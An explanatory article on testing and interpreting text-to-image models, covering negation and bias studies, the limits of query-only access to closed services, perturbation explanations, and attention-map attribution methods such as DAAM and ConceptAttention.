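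Average accuracy for colour fell from 85.0 per cent with prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3 per cent with prompts like "a non-red cup". A model that ignored colour words would often satisfy the second prompt by accident, since most colours are not red. A score this low suggests that naming a colour tends to produce it, with or without "non". In 41.5 per cent of all failed statements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt ruled out. For "near" and "far from", negation made almost no difference (45.8 against 43.2 per cent). The scoring may exaggerate the drop for colour, because a colour nearly tied for the best fit passes a positive statement but fails a negated one, though this is unlikely to account for the whole 54-point drop.

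Commercial models have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) used prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" and an index of how well a model suppresses the unwanted thing. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09, more than three times the open models' scores. OpenAI has since released newer image models.

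### When no single picture is wrong

All these tests score pictures one at a time, but some hypotheses concern only the whole set. If a model draws a man almost every time it is given the prompt "photo portrait of a clerk", it has a tendency worth measuring, even though each picture is correct on its own.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) measured such tendencies for 146 professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2. Invented people have no gender or ethnicity for a program to identify, so the researchers compared the profession portraits with 2,040 reference portraits. They generated these from 68 prompts that combined four gender phrases, such as "woman" or "non-binary person", with 17 ethnicity phrases. An image model turned each reference portrait into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 24 groups of similar-looking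 portraits. The researchers then placed each profession portrait in its nearest group and checked which prompt words were common there. The most common group, with 40 per cent of the profession portraits, contained mainly reference portraits whose prompts specified "man" or no gender, and "White" or "Caucasian".

The comparison used US labour statistics, with professions sorted into five bins by their share of women. In the middle bin, women make up 47.1 per cent of workers, but the share of pictures in groups where "woman" was a leading prompt word was 32.2 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23.1 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 6.0 for DALL·E 2, each with a 95 per cent interval of less than one point either way. In the bin with the most women, where they make up 86.8 per cent of workers, the models' shares were 83.0, 78.3 and 56.3 per cent, in the same order. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to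 the labour statistics where one gender dominates but fell short in balanced professions, while DALL·E 2 fell short throughout.

The narrow intervals account only for the sampling of pictures, not for the choice of 24 groups or the biases of the image model that produced the vectors. The percentages are also an indirect measure, because a picture in a group where "woman" is a leading word may not show a woman. US employment is only one possible standard. Comparing a model with it can show whether the model exaggerates an existing imbalance, but not what the right balance would be. The researchers had access to DALL·E 2 only through an interface, so they could not tell whether OpenAI altered their prompts or served the same model from day to day.

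### Causes that a failure rate cannot separate

When a model draws a red cup for "a non-red cup", the text encoder may have produced nearly the same vectors for "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Or the vectors may differ but the denoiser may not use the difference, perhaps because few training captions mention what a picture lacks. Strong guidance could also amplify "red" until it overrides everything else. Each of these causes would give the same failure rate. In a commercial service, a prompt rewriter or a filter could also be responsible, as one apparently was for the donkey's tug-of-war.

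Success is just as ambiguous, since the 87 per cent for a child touching a bowl could come from a general grasp of "touching" or from many photographs of children with bowls. Varying the prompts further can make one explanation less likely, as the monkey and iguana prompts did, but it cannot show which part of the network produced the result.

Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negation. Accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent. The original encoder may not have been the main obstacle. Or the new encoder's vectors may have distinguished "red" from "non-red", but in a way that the denoiser, trained with the old encoder, could not use.

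## Explaining a model that can only be queried

Elfatairy and colleagues could replace the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its weights are public. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can do this with the generators these companies run. Without the weights, a researcher cannot read activations, compute gradients, or remove a component to see what changes in the picture. The researcher can only vary the prompt and a few settings and compare the results.

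The service that answers these queries also contains programs besides the image model. These may rewrite the prompt, block the request or discard the picture, and the company can change any of them. Queries alone can therefore explain only the behaviour of the whole service at the time of the test.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose and let users fix

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Create image*, the reference page for requests sent directly to an image model, listed settings for size, quality, file format, filter strictness and number of pictures, but none for the seed. DALL·E 2 had no seed setting either, according to a reply in *How to set seed parameters in Dall E?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A researcher therefore can't give two prompts the same random numbers.

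The reference page listed dated versions of GPT Image 2 and 2.5, but only undated names for the newer GPT Image 2.6. If OpenAI changed the weights behind an undated name without announcing it, outsiders could detect the change only by repeating old prompts.

OpenAI's chat models also automatically revise the prompt when developers request a picture through them. As of 23 November 2026, OpenAI returned the revised text along with the picture. In an example from its guide, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, but it is unclear which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and the style is warm. A researcher who saw only the original prompt and the picture might think that the image model had resolved the ambiguity.

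Direct requests avoid the chat model, but OpenAI does not return a revised prompt for them. The reference page mentions a "prompt_rewriter" option in a note on vector graphics without explaining it, so these prompts may be rewritten too.

GPT Image 2.6 also plans a picture before rendering it. Users can set the amount of planning to low, medium or high, but the response does not include the plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode in ChatGPT that can search the web before it makes a picture. With this mode, the same prompt may give a different result a week later because a web page has changed.

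Filters affect which pictures a researcher sees. As of 15 November 2026, OpenAI filtered all prompts and all generated pictures. After a block, developers may learn whether the prompt or the picture caused it and the broad category, such as violence, but not the classifier's score. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 pictures right and the filter removes 20 of the wrong ones. The researcher sees 50 correct pictures out of 80, a success rate of 62.5 per cent instead of 50. By counting the blocked requests, the researcher can tell that pictures are missing, but not what they showed.

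Google calls its current image models Nano Banana. As of 19 October 2026, the code examples in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* set proportions, size and file type. None sets a seed, though the service may still accept one. Some examples let the model use Google Search, which raises the same problem as OpenAI's thinking mode.

Google also redirects some requests to newer models. On 8 October 2026, it began sending requests for the text model Gemini 3.7 Flash to its replacement, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its release notes, but a researcher who was using the old model to judge pictures and missed the announcement would have switched models mid-study.

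Companies also withdraw models. OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its developer service on 12 May 2026, after the six months' notice recorded in its *Deprecations*. It removed them from ChatGPT on 30 August, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Nobody outside the company can now repeat Conwell and Ullman's tests of relations, or the DALL·E 2 part of *Stable Bias*, on the original model.

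More recent models have had shorter lives. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's schedule as of 18 November 2026 and Google's *Gemini deprecations* as of December 2025. Those for the preview model come from Google's release notes and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. For OpenAI's models, the first date is the one in the version's name.

| Model | Release or version date | Shutdown date | Time available |
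|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6 February 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 9 months |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 16 December 2025 | 1 December 2026, as scheduled | 11½ months |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview (Google) | 26 February 2026 | 17 July 2026 on Google Cloud | under 5 months |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 21 April 2026 | 10 February 2027, as scheduled | under 10 months |

OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before shutting down an image model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. A research group that sets out to replicate a published paper may need more time than that.

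### Finding out which words matter

Perturbation methods need only queries. They change the input many times, record how the output responds, and fit a simple model to the results. SMILE (Statistical Model-agnostic Interpretability with Local Explanations) is one such method, based on an older one called LIME. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapted it to language models and to image editors that follow written instructions. Applied to a prompt for a picture, it has four steps:

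1. Make variants of the prompt by leaving out words.
2. Generate pictures for each variant.
3. Measure how far the results differ from those for the full prompt. Dehghani uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of outputs into another.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this difference from the words present, giving more weight to variants close to the original prompt.

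For a question about one attribute, such as why a car is red, the researcher can replace the distance with a score for redness. The linear model then minimises

$$\sum_j w_j\left(s_j-\theta_0-\sum_i \theta_i z_{ji}\right)^2,\qquad w_j=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_j^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s_j$ is the average score for variant $j$, and $z_{ji}$ is 1 if the variant contains word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The distance between the variant and the full prompt is $\delta_j$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $w_j$ falls with distance. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the estimated effect of word $i$.

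Take the prompt "a red vintage car", and suppose that a judge scores how well the pictures fit the word "red".

| Words kept | Score for "red" | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "red" and "vintage" | 0.80 | 0.7925 |
| "vintage" only | 0.30 | 0.3075 |
| "red" only | 0.75 | 0.7575 |
| neither | 0.28 | 0.2725 |

Adding "red" raises the score by 0.50 when "vintage" is present and by 0.47 when it is absent, an average of 0.485. Adding "vintage" raises the score by 0.05 when "red" is present and by 0.02 when it is absent, an average of 0.035. With equal weights, the linear model returns these averages. If each missing word halves a variant's weight, the effects become 0.49 and 0.04, because comparisons nearest the full prompt count for more.

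These effects depend on what the model draws when a word is missing. A car always has some colour, so the model may draw a red car even after "red" is removed from the prompt. If the service rewrites prompts, the rewriter may also put the word back. In either case, the effect of "red" would look small even if the image model always drew a red car when the word was present.

A linear model also fails when one word's effect depends on another. Suppose pictures score 0.90 for "sausage" when the prompt contains both "hot" and "dog", and 0.05 in every other case. The linear model gives each word an effect of 0.425. It predicts 0.69 for the full phrase, 0.26 for "dog" alone, and −0.16 for neither word, even though a score can't be negative. Adding a term for the pair fixes this, but covering every pair in a ten-word prompt takes 45 terms.

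Cost also grows quickly with prompt length. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, so using 20 seeds for each takes 20,480 images. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's price calculator showed an example price of $0.02469 per image for GPT Image 2.6. At that price, the experiment would cost about $506, before charges for the prompts. A 20-word prompt would need almost 21 million images, at about $518,000. Researchers therefore test only a sample of the subsets. Dehghani used 30 variants in several tests, and generating 20 images for each of 30 variants would cost about $15.

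Detecting a small effect takes more pictures than detecting a large one. If scores for single pictures have a standard deviation of 0.2, then with 20 pictures for each of the four variants above, the standard error of both effects is about 0.045. That is small enough to establish the effect of "red" but not that of "vintage", even before allowing for the judge's mistakes.

In one test, Dehghani gave the image editor Instruct-Pix2Pix the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing". Variants of the instruction produced snowy scenes when they contained "snowing" and not otherwise, so the high weight for this word is believable. However, an editor starts from an existing picture, which keeps most of the scene constant. The results may be less clear for a model that generates images from a prompt alone, because deleting one word can change the whole picture.

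Dehghani tested the explanations in several ways, including whether they stay similar when the wording changes slightly and whether they match reference answers about which words should matter. Matching the reference answers makes an explanation plausible, but a model can respond to a word that no one expected. Her fidelity test is more informative because it compares the linear model's predictions with the real model's responses. Even a perfect score would show only that the linear model imitates the service's behaviour near one prompt, since very different computations can produce the same responses.

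### The hidden vocabulary of DALL·E 2

Two studies from 2022 used queries to investigate more than which words matter. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) argued that the gibberish in DALL·E 2's pictures had meaning. They prompted the model with "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", copied the nonsense words from the picture, and used them as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Repeating the farmer experiment gave a longer phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which seemed to mean bugs or pests.

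They next tested whether the words could be combined. When they put "eating" between the bird phrase and the bug phrase, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. They also asked for the bird phrase in different artistic styles, and the pictures mostly showed birds but sometimes flying insects. A picture of two whales talking about food contained the string "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", which produced pictures of seafood when they used it as a prompt.

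Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that the bug phrase gave bugs in about half the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest, and that finding reliable strings took a lot of experimentation. Such a search can succeed by chance. If one nonsense string in twenty looked consistent by luck, a search through 50 strings would find at least one 92 per cent of the time. They also reported no baseline for unrelated gibberish. If most nonsense prompts lead to animals, a phrase that gives bugs half the time is less surprising.

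Others soon had trouble reproducing the results. Benjamin Hilton, a researcher with access to DALL·E 2, reported on Twitter that adding "3D render" to the bug phrase produced images of sea-related things instead of bugs. He thought the results looked more like random noise than a secret language. His trials were also informal, but a word with a stable meaning should keep that meaning when the prompt asks for a different style.

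The bird phrase was more reliable, and word fragments offer a simpler explanation for it. CLIP's text encoder splits unfamiliar strings into shorter pieces that also occur in other words. Aaron Snoswell pointed out in *The Conversation* in 2022 that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name of the swift family. Raphaël Millière tested the general idea in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) by building new words from pieces of real ones. DALL·E 2 produced images of birds when given "uccoisegeljaros", which he made from the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds.

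Millière's experiment is better evidence than a search through gibberish because he chose the meaning before he saw the pictures. It shows that word fragments can be enough to produce the intended picture, but not that they explain every string in the original paper. It also fits Daras and Dimakis's own conjecture that CLIP gives the bird phrase a vector close to that of "bird". It makes it unnecessary to suppose that DALL·E 2 had developed its own vocabulary. With the text encoder's weights, anyone could have checked the distance between the two vectors directly.

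### One word, two objects

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, studied a more regular error. People settle on one meaning for each word in a sentence, so "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" is about either an animal or a piece of sports equipment. DALL·E 2 drew both in 11 of 12 pictures. Across 17 prompts with ambiguous words and 12 pictures for each, both meanings appeared in 164 of 204 pictures, or 80 per cent. (The paper's text gives the total as 216, which does not match its own table.)

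They also found that a word could affect an object it did not describe. For "a fish and a gold ingot", all 12 pictures showed a golden fish. To check whether DALL·E 2 drew golden fish by default, they ran the control prompt "a fish and an ingot", and none of the 12 pictures showed one. Over six pairs of this kind, the shared property appeared in 97.2 per cent of pictures for the test prompts and 15.2 per cent for the controls.

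In ten more pairs, the word that leaked named an object. "A zebra and a street" produced pedestrian crossings in 10 of 12 pictures, and "a zebra and a gravel street" produced none. Across the ten pairs, the averages were 92.5 and 6.6 per cent.

The controls make this strong evidence that the wording caused the error, although some pairs provide weaker evidence. "A ladybug and a person" showed the leaked property in 11 of 12 pictures, and its control showed it in 6 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 7 per cent of the time. Rassin and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the error, and more specific wording usually prevented it. For example, "a fruit bat" produced pictures of only the animal.

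The prompt "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both the bird and the construction machine called a crane, although the word "crane" was not in the prompt. "A bird and a construction site" did not have this effect. The researchers suggested that DALL·E 2 first maps the prompt to concepts and only then renders them. But the pictures are also consistent with the denoiser drawing a tall machine because its shape resembles a long-necked bird, without any shared concept of "crane".

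Rassin and colleagues did not settle whether the fault lay in the text encoding, the image generator or both. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that CLIP's vectors do not record which property belongs to which object. Testing this would have required changing the text vectors while keeping the rest of the model fixed, which DALL·E 2's interface did not allow.

### Studying an open model instead

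Researchers usually study a model with public weights instead and assume that the closed one works the same way. In *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022), Jennifer White and Ryan Cotterell used Stable Diffusion to study the double bats. When they added the text vectors of two different words and gave the sum to the denoiser, the picture could contain both things. They then found that CLIP's vector for an ambiguous word behaves like a sum of vectors for its meanings, and that they could influence which meaning appeared by editing that vector.

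This is causal evidence about Stable Diffusion, and no one could obtain the same kind of evidence from DALL·E 2. The explanation may well hold for DALL·E 2 too, since it also used a version of CLIP. But DALL·E 2 had an additional network that turned the text vector into a predicted image vector before image generation began, and this network could have separated the meanings or mixed them further.

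Preliminary tests by Rassin and colleagues give another reason for caution about studying a substitute model. DALL·E mini, a much smaller open model, drew only the more common meaning of ambiguous words, so studying it in place of DALL·E 2 would have revealed no error to explain. Stable Diffusion made the error less often than DALL·E 2, partly because it often failed to follow the prompt. Rassin and colleagues suspected that the weaker models avoided the error only because of their lower capacity.

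An open model is a reasonable stand-in for a closed one only if it makes the same error on the same prompts and controls. The researcher can then use the mechanism found in the open model to predict how the closed one will respond to new prompts. Suppose there is an even chance that the two models share the mechanism. If they do, the prediction succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and if they don't, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time for other reasons. A success raises the probability of a shared mechanism only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or 69 per cent. A successful prediction is much stronger evidence if it would have been unlikely under any other mechanism.

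Findings from one model are harder to apply to another the more their designs differ. For example, a finding about how Stable Diffusion's denoiser uses CLIP vectors may not apply to an autoregressive generator such as GPT-4o's.

### Proposals for wider access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than queries. Their argument is about AI systems in general, but each step applies to image generators. Queries reveal failures only on the inputs that someone tries, and they do not let an auditor study components separately, such as a filter and the model behind it. Explanations made without internal access are often unreliable and give developers little help in fixing faults. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for failures, and can retrain the model slightly to check for abilities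 that normal prompts do not reveal. The paper also recommends giving auditors information that the weights do not contain, such as documentation and details of the training data. OpenAI describes the training data for its image models only in general terms.

Query-only studies can still answer questions about a service's output, such as whether it draws too few women as clerks. Access to a model's weights also does not guarantee an explanation. Elfatairy and colleagues changed the text encoder, but this did not settle what caused the negation errors.

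Developers have reasons to keep the weights private. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a company cannot recall them after a leak. Someone who obtains them can run the model without the company's filters, and competitors can learn how the model was designed.

Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a real risk, but think developers can reduce it without limiting auditors to queries. They describe several intermediate forms of access. In grey-box access, the auditor sees only some of the model's internal values. In what they call de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, under security rules and confidentiality agreements like those in other industries.

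The easiest improvements to a text-to-image service would be a seed setting, dated versions that stay available for several years, and a record of every rewritten prompt. None of these requires a company to release its weights. Returning text vectors or activations would reveal more about the model, but it would let researchers check where the two meanings of "bat" enter the image. If auditors could also edit those vectors on the developer's computers, they could repeat White and Cotterell's experiment on a closed model. They would still need some assurance that they were examining the model the public uses.

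## Mapping prompt words to regions of the image

Anyone with a U-Net's parameters can record its attention weights, which measure how strongly each image patch draws on each prompt word as the model generates the image. Since 2022, researchers have turned these weights into heat maps that seem to show which part of the image a word such as "cube" produced, but they disagree about how much the maps explain.

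### How DAAM makes a heat map

The best-known method is DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which Tang and colleagues developed for Stable Diffusion. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation with their own learned matrices. Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 of these heads in total, so a picture made in 30 steps yields 3,840 maps for each token. DAAM combines such maps in four steps:

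1. Record the weight that each patch gives to the word, for every head, layer and step.
2. Enlarge all the maps to the size of the picture, because some layers work on coarser grids than others.
3. Add the maps together.
4. For a sharp outline, keep only the pixels whose total is at least a chosen fraction of the highest total.

In symbols, the map for word $w$ at pixel $(x,y)$ is

$$D_w[x,y]=\sum_{t,\,l,\,h}\tilde A_w^{(t,l,h)}[x,y]$$

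where $\tilde A_w^{(t,l,h)}$ is the enlarged map from head $h$ of layer $l$ at step $t$. The outline contains every pixel with $D_w[x,y]\ge\tau\max D_w$, where $\tau$ is the chosen fraction.

To test the maps, Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from photo captions and 100 from captions whose nouns they had swapped at random. Two annotators outlined the objects. The score was intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and the object share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If the map covers 60 squares, the object covers 50 and they share 40, the score is 40/70, or 57 per cent.

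With $\tau=0.4$, DAAM's mean score on the ordinary captions was 64.8 per cent for 80 common kinds of object and 60.7 per cent for all countable nouns. Marking the whole picture as the object scored about 20 per cent. DAAM's scores were only slightly lower on the swapped captions, at 60.8 and 58.3 per cent, so the maps also work for unusual scenes. Leaving out some steps or layers made the outlines worse.

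Verbs and adjectives have no outlines to compare with the maps, so people rated the maps on a five-point scale. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", while those for numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues presented these ratings as evidence that the maps are plausible, which is a weaker claim than saying they are faithful.

### Overlap between related words

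Overlap between two words' maps might help explain why models mix up objects. Tang and colleagues compared 8,000 pairs of grammatically linked words from 1,000 captions. Nouns joined by "and" had a mean IoU of 38.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for words that referred to the same thing. Unrelated words had a mean IoU of 47.5 per cent, so a moderate overlap is normal.

Adjectives had wider maps than the nouns they described. On average, 78 per cent of the noun's map lay inside the adjective's, but only 62 per cent of the adjective's lay inside the noun's. To test whether adjectives also affected this wider area, the researchers replaced "rusty" in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" with "metallic" or "wooden", reusing the first picture's attention weights to keep the layout the same. The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. The adjective's effect, like its map, extended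 beyond the noun, although the researchers showed only a few such cases.

Another test used 1,000 prompts that each named two objects. About half paired objects of the same general kind, such as a giraffe and a zebra, and the rest paired unlike objects, such as a cake and a bus. Both objects appeared in 52 per cent of the pictures for similar pairs and 61 per cent for unlike pairs. The two objects' maps overlapped about twice as much for similar pairs, with a mean IoU of 46.7 against 22.9. When overlap was low, 72 to 78 per cent of pictures were correct, compared with 10 to 36 per cent when it was high.

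Overlapping attention may cause the two animals to merge, or the maps may overlap because the picture contains only one animal and its patches fit both words. The second explanation cannot fully account for the correlation, since similar pairs had more overlap even after the researchers separated correct pictures from incorrect ones.

*Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) traces part of the overlap to the text encoder. If "giraffe" and "zebra" have similar text vectors, their keys are similar too, so every patch gives both words similar scores, and their maps look alike before either animal has taken shape. The paper found this link between text vectors and maps, though it weakened during generation. It also found that the vectors poorly reflect which words belong together grammatically, so "red" may not share a map with the object it describes.

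### Concept maps for diffusion transformers

A U-Net's text vectors stay fixed, so a researcher can map even a word that was not in the prompt by computing the word's keys and comparing them with the recorded queries. In a diffusion transformer such as FLUX.1, the text vectors change from layer to layer. A new word therefore has no vector in the tenth layer unless it has passed through the first nine, and adding it to the prompt would change the picture.

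Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved this with extra tokens that read from the image but never write to it. The user lists single-word concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", and the T5 encoder turns each into a vector. In every double-stream block, the model processes these concept tokens with the same matrices as the prompt. The concept tokens attend to the image patches and to each other:

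$$o_c=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(q_c\,[k_x,k_c]^{\top}\right)[v_x,v_c]$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are queries, keys and values, $x$ marks image patches and $c$ marks concepts. The square brackets join two lists. The patches and prompt tokens attend only to one another, so adding the concepts doesn't change the image.

The map then comes from the outputs of the attention operation instead of its weights:

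$$\phi=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(o_x\,o_c^{\top}\right)$$

ConceptAttention compares each patch's output vector $o_x$ with each concept's output vector $o_c$, then uses a softmax to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1 for each patch. Helbling and colleagues averaged the maps from the last ten double-stream blocks. Because the shares add up to 1, the map for "dragon" depends on the other concepts in the list. If a patch scores 2 for "dragon" and 1 for "sky", the share for "dragon" is 0.73. Adding "lizard" with a score of 2 reduces it to 0.42, even though the image is the same.

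The researchers tested the method on two collections of photographs with outlined objects, ImageNet-Segmentation and PascalVOC. The table gives the share of correctly labelled pixels or patches, followed by the mean IoU, both as percentages.

| Method and model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one kind of object | PascalVOC, several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 64.52 / 47.62 | 64.28 / 45.01 | not tested |
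| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 78.47 / 64.56 | 72.76 / 55.95 | 62.89 / 10.97 |
| Attention weights, FLUX.1 | 74.92 / 59.90 | 80.37 / 54.77 | 79.52 / 27.04 |
| ConceptAttention, FLUX.1 | 83.07 / 71.04 | 87.85 / 76.45 | 86.99 / 51.39 |

The comparison with DAAM involves a change of both model and method. Switching from Stable Diffusion 2 to XL raised DAAM's IoU on ImageNet-Segmentation by 17 points. The two FLUX.1 rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same model, and there attention outputs scored 11 points higher than attention weights. Stopping the concepts from attending to each other removed most of this gain, leaving a score of 61.96.

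These tests used real photographs, which the researchers encoded and mixed with noise before running FLUX.1 on them. For the single-object tests, they also assumed the correct object name was known. The results therefore show that FLUX.1's activations can locate a dog in a photograph, but not which pixels the word "dog" affects during generation. A concept token has no effect on the picture by design, so its map can only show which patches resemble the concept.

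The same problem affects a method for finding social bias in Stable Diffusion. *BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) makes one map for a profession in the prompt and another for a gender or race that the prompt does not mention, then uses their overlap to measure how closely the model links the two. But both words describe the person in the picture, so their maps should overlap even in a model with no stereotypes. A word that was not in the prompt also cannot have influenced the image through attention.

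### Selecting attention heads

DAAM gives every head equal weight, although heads may respond to different things. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) scored the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 34 concepts, such as animals, colours and materials. A language model supplied ten words for each concept. While the image model generated 2,100 pictures, the researchers compared each head's queries with the keys of one word per concept. At every step, for each head, they added a point to the concept with the strongest average attention.

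To check the scores, they disrupted the heads one after another by multiplying their attention to the prompt's words by −2. When they started with the heads most relevant to materials, the copper in one picture disappeared after they had changed 11 heads. When they started with the least relevant, it stayed visible until they had changed 71. The intervention is crude, because attention weights are never negative in normal use. But it was the same in both orders, so the difference between them is good evidence that the scores identify heads that matter for the concept.

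In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) then made heat maps from only the 30 attention heads most relevant to animals. They tested these maps on 100 generated pictures of ten animals, using outlines from an automatic segmentation program as the reference. At the best threshold, the mean IoU was 77.7 per cent, compared with 75.4 for DAAM and 61.7 for maps from the 30 least relevant heads.

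The gain over DAAM is small and depends on the number of heads. At the same threshold, 20 heads scored 70.0 and 40 heads scored 74.1, both below DAAM. The researchers chose 30 heads because that number did best on these same pictures, so the advantage may shrink on new ones. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger, and choosing 30 heads is unlikely to explain it.

Selecting heads may be more useful for ambiguous words, though the evidence is a single example. For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", Stable Diffusion drew both an animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse", which sums across heads, covered both. A map from the animal heads covered only the animal, and one from the electronics heads covered only the computer mouse.

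### Why a large weight can have a small effect

A token's contribution to a patch is its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so a large weight on a short vector may add little. Suppose that a patch has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens:

| Token | Score | Weight after softmax | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
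| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

A heat map of attention weights would highlight the first token, even though the second contributes about seven times as much. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this point about transformers in general and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

The length of a token's contribution is still an incomplete measure of its effect, because two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel each other. Later layers may also amplify what a token adds or not use it. A token's vector can contain information from other words, so an effect that passes through "car" may come from "red". In some models, the vector can even contain the relation between two objects.

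In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found signs of such mixing in the attention maps. They trained small classifiers to identify the colour in prompts such as "a red car" from a single word's map. There were ten colours, so guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. For the five colours they reported, average accuracy was 76 to 93 per cent using the colour word's map, and 16 to 80 per cent using the map for "car". The pattern of weights for "car" can therefore depend on the colour, even though a viewer would read the map as showing only where the car is.

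### Deleting or replacing the word

Agreement with an object's outline is also a poor test of faithfulness. In Tang and colleagues' test, the segmentation network Mask R-CNN scored 82.9 per cent on the 80 kinds of object it was trained to recognise, well above DAAM's 64.8. Mask R-CNN had no part in generating the pictures, so its outlines cannot show how Stable Diffusion used the prompt. A faithful map may also differ from the object's outline. If "rusty" changes the whole shed as well as the shovel, the map for "rusty" should cover both.

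A more direct test is to delete or replace the word and generate the picture again with the same seed. If the map is faithful, the changes should appear mainly in its bright areas, and words with strong maps should cause larger changes than words with weak ones. Researchers can run the same test on closed models, but they have no attention map to compare with the result.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, ran such a test on photographs with Stable Diffusion 2.1. In place of a fixed seed, they used the noise that would reproduce each photograph, which they found by using a deterministic sampler in reverse. They then generated the picture again with a word missing or replaced. Removing or replacing some words had no visible effect, even though those words' heat maps highlighted the right object. In a picture of a woman in a hospital,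 deleting "bed" left the bed in place, presumably because the rest of the prompt already implied one.

They compared attention with a measure called conditional mutual information. It adds noise to the picture and compares the denoiser's predictions with and without the word:

$$i_j=\frac12\int\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\!\left[\big(\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid c)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid y,c)\big)_j^2\right]d\alpha$$

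Here $y$ is the word, $c$ is the rest of the prompt, $x_\alpha$ is the picture at noise level $\alpha$, and $j$ is a location in it. If the two predictions agree at every noise level, the word adds nothing to what the rest of the prompt already supplies.

This measure was slightly worse than DAAM at outlining objects, with a mean IoU of 33.6 per cent against 35.4. But it was much better at predicting how much a picture would change after the researchers deleted a word. Doing well on outlines therefore did not make a method better at predicting a word's effect. (DAAM had scored 65 on Tang and colleagues' generated pictures, which also shows how much these scores depend on the test.)

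The comparison gives conditional mutual information an advantage, because that measure already includes a small deletion test at every noise level. Both methods predicted the changed pixels fairly well when deleting a word changed only one part of the picture, but poorly when it altered the whole scene.

A defender of attention maps could also object that deleting a word doesn't show how the model drew the original picture. The model may have used "bed" to draw the bed in that picture and relied on "hospital" only once "bed" was gone. The map would then correctly describe the original picture, even though deleting the word changed nothing. To test this, a researcher could keep the prompt and set only the attention to "bed" to zero, though the vector for "hospital" may still contain some information about "bed".

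### Edits as causal evidence

The best argument for attention maps is that changing them changes the picture in predictable ways. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) generated a picture with Google's Imagen model and saved its attention weights. They then changed a word in the prompt and generated again from the same seed, replacing the new attention weights with the saved ones but keeping the value vectors from the new prompt. This turned a lemon cake into a pumpkin cake with the same shape and background. Without the saved weights, the same seed gave a cake with a completely different structure.

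They could also choose which part of the picture to preserve. Reusing only the weights for "butterfly" kept the butterfly and let its surroundings change. Scaling the weights for one word strengthened or weakened its effect, for example changing how much snow lay on a mountain. These edits are causal evidence that cross-attention weights influence the image's layout and how strongly a word affects the image.

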